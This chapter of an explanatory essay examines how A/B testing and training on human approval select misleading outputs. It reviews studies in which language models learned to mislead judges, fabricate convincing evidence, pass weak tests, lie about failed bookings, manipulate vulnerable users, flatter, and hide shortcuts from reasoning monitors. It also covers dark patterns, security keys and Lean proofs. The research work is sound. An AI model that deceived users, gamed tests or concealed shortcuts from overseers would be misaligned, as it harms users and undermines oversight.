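### How counting sign-ups selects misleading pages

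Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had. With such a measure, an A/B test can favour a misleading checkout page, just as it could favour a smaller "Sponsored" label. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a company shows each of two pages to 100,000 people.

| | Price beside the button | Price in small print |
|---|---|---|
| Joined on purpose | 7,500 | 7,000 |
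| Joined without realizing it | 500 | 2,500 |
| Total sign-ups | 8,000 | 9,500 |

The page with the small print gets 1,500 more sign-ups, although fewer people chose to join. The test counts accidental sign-ups as successes, and the company will keep the page unless somebody checks whether the new subscribers meant to sign up. If the company repeats the test every week, making small changes to the previous winner, the page can gradually become much more misleading without anyone deciding to mislead.

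A longer test would help only a little. Some of the 2,500 would cancel when the first charge appeared on their card, but others wouldn't notice it for months, and a slow cancellation process would keep more of them subscribed. A better measure would be how many people know a week later that they have subscribed and what it costs. The company could find this out with a short survey of a few hundred new subscribers.

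Selection of this kind may explain how some of Amazon's pages came about, though the public record doesn't show who first put the price in small print, or why. Selection can't explain why Amazon kept the pages. No jury ever weighed the FTC's evidence, but if its account is right, executives knew that customers were joining by accident, had clearer designs available and turned them down to protect subscriber numbers. On that account, they may never have wanted to deceive any particular customer, but they knowingly kept a design that deceived people. The cancellation process is even harder to attribute to selection alone, since employees had studied its complications and developed simpler versions that executives didn't adopt.

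An AI model can also produce dark patterns without being asked. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented online shop, giving it neutral instructions with a business goal, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five, and only four people expressed concern about the result. The model was GPT-4, now several generations old, but a sales target can lead to a misleading page in the same way when a company uses A/B tests.

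### Rules for designers

Since users struggle to protect themselves, lawmakers have increasingly put the duty on companies. Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* lists it among the main new rules, together with Recital 67, which explains the article and covers designs that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A platform therefore cannot defend a misleading page produced through A/B testing by showing that nobody intended harm.

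Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. It also excludes many of the most common dark patterns, because the EU's older laws on unfair selling and data protection already cover them. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) argues that EU rules in this area protect consumers who have ordinary human biases, and that lawmakers have in effect chosen to defend people's autonomy without working out what it means. It is hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation without defining autonomy.

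The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some of the gaps, for instance on subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies will probably not have to comply for some years.

American law depends more on what a company knew. To win civil penalties of the kind Amazon paid, the FTC has to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that its knowledge can fairly be inferred. This requirement helps explain why the complaint quotes so many internal memos. It may also discourage companies from studying whether their customers are confused, because the results could end up in court.

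Rules for designers have a big advantage over advice for users because a better page also protects people who never notice anything wrong. But companies adapt to rules just as phishers adapt to filters. Strahilevitz, who helped write California's regulations on dark patterns, is studying with others whether the regulations have made dark patterns less common. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the rules seem to be working so far, but companies are exploiting gaps and inventing designs that the regulators didn't foresee.

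### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot has few buttons, so its dark patterns are usually in the text. For *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 660 prompts to test for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, flattering the user and encouraging the user to treat the chatbot as a friend. They sent the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had other AI models grade the replies.

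On average, 48% of replies contained the behaviour the prompt tested for. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", which meant changing the meaning of a text the user had only wanted reworded. Flattery was the least common, at 13%.

These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour. The definitions are also broad. They count answering a dangerous request as a dark pattern, though it doesn't steer the user into anything, and a model that changes the meaning of a paragraph may just be bad at rewording. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The method is probably the most lasting contribution, since a developer can run the same 660 prompts on every new version and see which behaviours become more common.

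*DarkBench* involved no users, so it can't show whether the behaviour affects anyone. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) tested whether such behaviour affects users in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They looked at how six popular companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner, replied when users said goodbye. In around 40% of the replies, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

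The researchers then used similar replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative goodbyes increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. As with the identity-protection plan, the backlash was worse when the tactics were heavy-handed, in this case when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A company that measured only the length of conversations would see the gain immediately but the loss much later, and might not connect the two.

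People don't always recognize manipulation by a language model. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues had 34 people compare manipulative replies with neutral ones. Exaggerated agreement and slanted wording made some of them suspicious, but others took the same behaviour for ordinary helpfulness. A slanted recommendation is harder to spot than a preselected box because it looks like any other recommendation.

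### What carries over to AI outputs

Telling people that chatbots can mislead them will probably do little, since general awareness did little against dark patterns. Teaching them to recognize particular faults is more promising, but the faults worth teaching are the ones people miss, such as hidden information. If a chatbot correctly explains a legal time limit to a law student but leaves out an exception, nothing on the screen will look wrong to the student. Asking what exceptions there are would be a useful habit, because it doesn't depend on noticing that one is missing.

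The lesson about measurement also applies to companies that build AI products. A company might choose between two versions of a coding agent's permission prompt by counting how many tasks users finish with each. A version with a big "Always allow" button would probably win, for the same reason as the checkout page with the small print. The company could instead ask a sample of users what they had just allowed. Training a model on human ratings selects answers much as counting finished tasks selects prompts.

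Rules based on effects should carry over to AI better than rules based on what a company knew. The FTC could quote memos that Amazon employees wrote about accidental sign-ups. If a model learns to make a kind of mistake that its raters overlook, there may be no such memo, because nobody at the company has noticed. A regulator who had to prove knowledge would then have no case, but one who only had to show the effect could test the model on questions with known answers.

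Users know more when they face a dark pattern than when they face a wrong answer. A shopper knows whether they wanted Prime, and a charge on their card eventually reveals the mistake. This made it possible to identify and refund millions of customers. The law student doesn't know the right time limit, and no similar charge reveals a wrong one. Studies of dark patterns measured how well people stick to what they want when a design pushes against it, so they are much weaker evidence of how well people can judge whether something is true.

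A web page is also easier to police than a chatbot. Everyone in an A/B test sees one of two versions, so a researcher can take a screenshot and a regulator can order a change. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and a slanted recommendation may appear in one conversation out of fifty. Finding it requires many prompts and a grader who can recognize what users overlook.

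## Language models trained on human approval

Several earlier sections assumed that a model trained on approval ends up making mainly the mistakes that people overlook. If so, experiments with planted errors and obviously dangerous commands make people look better at judging AI outputs than they are. To test the assumption, researchers need versions of a model from before and after such training, people to judge both, and tasks with known answers.

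Wen and colleagues ran an experiment like this in 2024. Other researchers later found serious faults in half of it.

### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, a model answered questions about texts that averaged roughly 4,000 words. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could look at the text, but few people can read that much in that time, so they had to rely partly on the argument.

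In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles from a benchmark, and the judges had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The benchmark has about 34 tests per puzzle, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

Wen and colleagues hired the 35 reading judges through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten programming judges were students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers dropped applicants who agreed with the model blindly or worked carelessly, and they paid more for correct decisions. The judges were therefore probably more careful than most chatbot users.

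Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and the other from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they studied how their judges tested programs. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Based on this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This measure agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

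Approval rose in all three experiments, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| | Reading, reward from verdicts on this task | Reading, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
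| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call a wrong output that a judge accepts a "false positive". In the terms used here it is a miss.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted misses only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. That left about 100 outputs from each version, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The rises are still too large to be due to chance.

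The judges were at least as careful after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

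The judges may have become more lenient, but leniency alone can't explain their errors. About half of the reading answers were right, so a judge who accepted every answer would be mistaken about half the time. When the model was trained with the reward from verdicts on this task, judges were mistaken 58.5% of the time, which suggests that the wrong answers had become more convincing than the right ones. In signal detection terms, d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, had probably fallen below zero.

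### How wrong outputs came to look right

Before training, many of the model's wrong answers showed signs of being wrong. In one example, the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Some of the evidence it made up was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model still made up evidence, but the evidence fitted the answer. A judge who accepted one argument about the economics of academic publishing cited its invented statistics as a reason. The trained model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even a judge who checked the quotation against the text could be misled.

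The programs changed in three ways. First, wrong programs became better at passing the judges' own tests. On one puzzle, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its judge wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its judge tried. This happened because the training reward gives full marks to a program that handles simple inputs and fails on hard ones, and the judges also tried simple inputs.

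Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. Judges who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs now often passed.

The third change was that the trained model made fewer of the errors people look for first. Judges often began by scanning for code that would crash in unusual cases, such as a line that reads the two previous items in a list when there might be only one. The untrained model made this mistake fairly often, which let judges reject the program within seconds. Having fewer such mistakes improved the programs, but judges lost a quick sign that the rest of the code might be wrong too, much as employees lost spelling mistakes as a sign of phishing.

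Wen and colleagues also tested whether software that examines the model's internal activity as it writes could catch what the judges missed. It detected faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Developers who test their detectors only on models deliberately trained to deceive may therefore overestimate how well those detectors work.

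### Rewarding correct answers

If the flawed reward caused the rise in misses, a model rewarded only for correct outputs shouldn't cause the same rise. Wen and colleagues tested this on 160 of the questions. They rewarded the reading model only for picking the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Both became more accurate, and their wrong outputs fooled people much less than those of the models trained on approval.

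In programming this is good evidence, because the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. The judges also became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The reading comparison is weaker because the reward ignored the argument, so training did not encourage good arguments for any answer, right or wrong. Judges found the model's arguments unconvincing and often chose "not sure". A fairer comparison would also have rewarded good arguments, but only for right answers.

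### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the reading task as a first step towards building on this experiment. Their trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, always A or always B. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they trace this behaviour to two problems in the original code.

One problem was that the code cut each text off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the remaining text, and it judged the text insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The other problem was that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the text, so it couldn't distinguish true quotations from invented ones. Since the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer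 and the reward model had no text to check it against, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

The human judges had the full text, so they really did accept more wrong answers. But ordinary training might not produce such a model.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the ChatbotArena reward and fixed these problems by giving both models the full text, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. The reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

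Their own check doesn't support their conclusion that the cut texts and the missing text in the reward model fully explain the original result. When they put both problems back but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. So changing the model or the instructions was enough to remove that pattern, and the full text explains the gain in accuracy. The check does show that the original result was fragile, which is a serious problem for a claim about standard training.

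Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They measured how often the model was right, but the most worrying finding concerned how often people accept its wrong answers. Both rates could rise together, though nobody measured whether they did. Suppose training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected version, and people's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after. They would be slightly better off overall, but much worse at noticing when the model was wrong.

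When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers for comparison, presumably with the same shortened texts, the model became more accurate. This also counts a little against the critics' argument that the model had no way to learn to answer correctly. It may have learned from the openings of the texts or the wording of the answers.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long document either, and that developers with small budgets often have to shorten texts during training. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but still describe the result as unintended.

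The reply is fair about the reward model, because a rater who compares two summaries of a contract may never open the contract. But even a hurried rater sometimes checks, and an invented quotation then lowers the model's reward, which never happened in this experiment. Asking a model about a text it mostly can't see is harder to defend as normal practice, and the paper didn't mention it. The reading results are best treated as evidence about an extreme case, in which neither the model nor the reward model standing in for the rater has access to the truth.

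The programming results are more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the puzzle descriptions, so most were complete. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could partly explain why the programs became harder to read. But the reward for passing simple tests can explain why wrong programs passed the judges' simple tests so often, which the length limit can't easily do.

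### Paid raters and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues think that training on approval has already rewarded a model for misleading people in a real product, and that the danger is greater when the approval comes from users than when it comes from paid raters (annotators).

Companies like user feedback because it is free and plentiful. A paid rater compares answers, usually with written instructions, while a user clicks a thumbs-up because an answer was pleasant or seemed to solve the problem. If the answer didn't solve the problem, the user may not find out until much later.

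Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out another difference. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so training can only favour tricks that work on annotators in general. It knows a good deal about the user, who has just described a problem and perhaps a state of mind. Training on users' clicks can therefore favour different tricks for different people. (Micah Carroll was a lead author of this paper as well as one of the critics of Wen and colleagues, so the critique didn't come from someone who thinks the problem is imaginary.)

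Williams and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, because training a chatbot to manipulate real people would be unethical and expensive. The model had four kinds of conversation with these simulated users.

In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had gone through. In the other conversations, users asked for support with a personal problem, advice on trying something risky such as smoking, or opinions on politics. The trained model encouraged harmful habits, left out the risks and agreed with extreme views. The model had already been through ordinary safety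 training, and its behavior changed within a few rounds.

The simulated users in this first set of experiments all rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from what the conversation revealed, and the result held even when the users' descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

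Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users get harmful replies and a reviewer reads 50 conversations at random, there is about a 36% chance that none of them involves those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the behaviour, since the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored about the same as the original.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful replies, even when the safe examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have believed that the problem was shrinking.

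The other remedy, having a separate AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but started talking users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter had removed the obvious form of the behaviour but didn't detect this one. Users would also find it harder to recognize, because they would discover a lie about a flight by the time they got to the airport, but might never suspect a question about the weather.

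These experiments show how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how common the feedback is. The researchers told the simulated users how to rate replies, and perhaps few real people with a drug problem would reward a chatbot for encouraging it. But the result about the 2% means that a few such users are enough for a model to learn the behavior. The booking task doesn't depend on vulnerable users, since anyone who can't see an error message may reward a reply that hides it.

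### The GPT-4o update

The critics probably had ChatGPT in mind, specifically the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' clicks. OpenAI's account of the update is useful because it lists what each kind of check had found before release.

| Check | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
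| Expert testers talking to the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery | None in the launch process |

The only warning was the experts' vague unease. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and was researching related behaviour, but did not yet check for flattery before a launch.

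The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

The experts had two advantages over the users in the A/B test. They knew OpenAI's written standard for how the model should behave, and they were judging the model rather than trying to get something done. A user who asks whether to quit a job and hears that the plan is brave has no obvious reason to click thumbs-down. Someone who asks ten different questions and gets ten compliments can see the flattery. Companies may learn more about their models from a few reviewers who compare many conversations with a written standard than from thousands of users who each rate one.

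The episode is useful evidence about training because it involved real users and a widely used model, but it wasn't an experiment. OpenAI made several changes at once and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The episode shows a model moving towards what users liked and away from what its developer wanted, while the developer's measures of quality still looked good. It doesn't show that people accepted more false answers.

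OpenAI said afterwards that bad behaviour of this kind could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add a test for flattery and to take testers' impressions more seriously. The new test should catch flattery next time, but it wouldn't catch a different fault that users like and nobody has thought to test for, so the broader promise about testers' impressions may matter more.

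### Training for persuasion

Approval is an indirect measure of how convincing an answer is, but researchers have also trained models directly to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political issues with language models, then measured how far people's views moved and how accurate the models' claims were. Some of the models had extra training for persuasion, either on examples of persuasive conversations or with a reward model that favoured persuasive replies.

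Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, though the researchers hadn't asked for false claims. Much of the gain in persuasion seems to have come from making more factual claims in each conversation, which could also explain the drop in accuracy if the models produced claims faster than they could get them right. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, so they could compare the average number of claims under each instruction with that instruction's effect on people's views.

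The model was meant to persuade people, but its inaccuracy was unintended. A sales chatbot trained on completed purchases could likewise start inventing product features.

A reader who judges an answer by how much evidence it offers can also be misled. A person who can list eight relevant facts usually knows the subject better than someone who can list two, but a model trained to persuade may give a long list only because training rewarded such lists. Eight claims also take about four times as long to check as two, so a busy reader will probably check a smaller share of them.

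### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers have considered requiring labels on text written by AI, partly in the hope that readers will examine it more critically. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read messages arguing for or against public policies, with a label that named an AI or a person as the writer, or with no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

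People overlooked the padlock and the small print under a chatbot's answers, but here they read the label, believed it and were persuaded anyway. That may be reasonable, because an argument for a policy is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it, and people could not tell from the label whether those reasons were true.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially compared with arguments attributed to a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought less of its source but were just as willing to use or share the advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds that in later studies, too, disclosure tends to change what people say about AI-written content more than what they do with it.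 Researchers who only ask for opinions may therefore overestimate how much a label changes behavior.

The survey also mentions an experiment in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they didn't know who had written it. Labeling the source might reduce that preference, but the law student with the question about time limits already knows that the answer came from a chatbot.

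Warnings about what AI can do have had better results. In the first experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a language model tried to change the political views of 1,992 people, some of whom got a general warning. The researchers measured the model's influence on a scale that combined people's stated views with a decision about donating real money. The warning reduced that influence by 1.81 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. The effect was about the same size across all the topics and versions of the warning that the researchers tested.

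The warning may have worked better than labels because it gave people information about the model's behaviour, while a label only identifies the writer. It is unclear whether the warning improved anyone's judgment, because it may have made people equally resistant to good and bad arguments, as some of the training against fake news did. Researchers could test this by having the model argue from accurate claims with some people and from false claims with others, then checking whether the warning reduces only the influence of the false ones.

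Habituation would probably also weaken a warning that people saw every time they used a chatbot.

### Penalizing what a model admits

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have other models read it, to find out whether a model solved a task properly or took a shortcut, such as rigging a test instead of fixing the program. This helps because the reasoning often describes shortcuts openly. Developers may be tempted to penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions one.

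Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this happened by accident in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

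If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts, while the number they couldn't see roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

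Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Under that policy, Google has to put up with reasoning it may not like, but the reasoning remains somewhat useful as evidence because training hasn't shaped it to look good.

Software did the scoring in the accident, so no person's approval was involved. It is still one of the clearest measurements of selection, because Google could count the shortcuts separately from the mentions of them. A chatbot's developer usually sees only the factual errors that somebody noticed.

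A model's reasoning can still be misleading even if it wasn't scored during training. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models reason privately before it replied, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A person who read it to check on the model would have seen encouragement of a drug habit explained as a way to help the user.

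### Where selection is well established

Training favours whatever the scoring can't distinguish from good work, and this is about as well established as anything in this field. It happened with the robot that only seemed to grasp objects, the programs that passed two easy tests and the shortcuts in Google's training run. In each case researchers could measure the real result separately from the score.

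There is good evidence that users' clicks can push a released model towards flattery, but it is less exact because OpenAI changed several things at once. So far, the only evidence that such training leads models to single out vulnerable people comes from simulated users.

The evidence is weakest for the case that matters most to the law student, in which ordinary training with paid raters makes a chatbot's false answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues measured this with human judges, but the reading half of their experiment had faults that probably exaggerated the effect. The programming half is more reliable, but it used only ten judges, its reward was based on tests rather than human verdicts, and its model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards.

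Larger models could mislead people either more or less than smaller ones. A more capable model has more ways to make a wrong answer look right, but it can also earn more reward by being right, as the corrected reading experiment suggests. OpenAI also lists correctness and safety among its rewards, and a convincing mistake earns less reward wherever software can check the answer.

To repeat the reading study properly, with a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 40%, researchers would need roughly 350 wrong answers from each version of the model. If the trained version were right 72% of the time, that would take about 1,250 questions. At three minutes per answer, judging both versions would take about 125 hours, compared with the 150 that Wen and colleagues used. Restricting the comparison to questions that both versions got wrong would take longer, but a company that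 already pays people to rate thousands of answers could easily afford it.

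## Security keys, machine-checked proofs and debate

Training and warnings are meant to help people spot bad material, but most help only a little. People with a security key are as easy to fool as before, but a phisher who fools them can no longer get into their account. Similarly, a machine can check some AI outputs so that people don't have to. For the rest, researchers have tried giving human judges a second AI that argues against the first.

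### How a security key works

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer, and a basic model costs about $20. A passkey does the same job using a phone or laptop the person already owns.

When an accountant registers a security key with a bank, the key creates a pair of matching numbers, one private and one public, for the bank's web address. The private number stays on the key, which uses it to produce signatures. The bank stores the public number, which it can use to check those signatures but not to forge them. Each login has four steps.

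1. The bank's site sends the browser a random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The key looks for a private number belonging to that address. If it has one, and the accountant touches the key, it signs the random number and the address.
4. The bank checks the signature, the random number and the address.

Suppose the accountant clicks a link in a phishing email and lands on a perfect copy of the bank's site. The browser gives the key the copy's address, and the key can't sign because it has no private number for that address. Even if the accountant fully trusts the page, they have no secret to type into it. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier login either, because the bank sends a new random number each time.

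A code sent by text message isn't tied to the site's address, so a fake site can ask for the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that by mid-2025 one phishing service, Tycoon 2FA, accounted for 62% of the phishing that Microsoft blocked. Codes from text messages and authenticator apps offer no protection against such services, because a person has to enter them.

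### Google's employees and users

Google began requiring security keys for all its employees in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it knew of no work account takeovers since then among its more than 85,000 employees. This is the company's own statement, with no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much the keys contributed. Employees may still have fallen for phishing emails during that time, as Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) pointed out. If they did, what they gave away wasn't enough to open an account.

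In 2022, employees at Cloudflare, an internet security company, got text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers tried to log in with stolen passwords but couldn't get past the security keys. The same campaign succeeded against Twilio, another technology company.

Google has better data on weaker methods. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues used more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack accounts to test fourteen kinds of extra check that Google makes when a login looks suspicious. The table combines their results with figures from a Google post quoted in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking* (2019).

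| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, such as where the user last logged in | As few as 73% | As few as 10% | No figure |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Security questions work badly against phishing because a fake page can ask the same questions, as Google explains in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Research shows that 2FA and other basic measures are incredibly effective* (2019). Codes sent by text message do worst against targeted attacks, in which the attacker asks the victim for the code. These codes blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks, but that figure is probably too optimistic today because phishing services that pass on victims' codes are now common.

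The checks also stopped many legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million, Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them.

### What a key leaves open

Lockouts like these are one reason adoption is incomplete. According to WorkOS, most organisations have not fully deployed keys or passkeys. Many sites that accept them also keep an older method for people who lose their device. Attackers can then use a phishing page to claim that the key isn't working and ask for a texted code instead. Cloudflare had switched off every other method, which is easier for an employer with a help desk than for a shop with millions of customers.

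Attackers can also get in through account recovery. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, and Adaptive Security's *Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2026) warns that the passkeys' safety then depends on how that account handles recovery. Malware can also copy the file that keeps a browser logged in, which lets the attacker use the account without logging in.

Some scams don't require stealing a password. If a thief posing as a supplier sends an accountant new bank details, the accountant can log in to the real bank with a security key and still send the money to the thief. The key confirms the bank's web address but doesn't check who should be paid.

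### A proof that Lean accepts

Like a login, a mathematical proof can be checked by a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it looks. Lean is a proof checker, a program that reads a proof written as code and accepts it only if every step follows exactly from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used Lean in this way for VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had posed in 1979. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

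determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that larger tables follow the same pattern. Each product multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds up all the possible products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion products, but a computer can find its determinant in a few thousand steps with a shortcut that depends on the minus signs. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications.

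An internal Claude model found and wrote up Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI published its own proof, also with a formal version, about four hours later. No mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when it came out. In the past that would have left the result in doubt for months, but Lean had already checked every step.

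### What people still judge

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. If a mistake in the definitions meant that no calculation counted as short, "The permanent has no short calculation" would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work than reading 73,000 lines, and the reader knows where to look.

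Announcements can't replace that reading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The claim in the paper and Lean version the company published was narrower than the one in the announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem matters. VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so they might have shortcuts the theorem doesn't rule out. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports two researchers' views. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the result went far beyond existing mathematical techniques, but that mathematicians still needed to find out how widely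 its methods apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP would need new methods.

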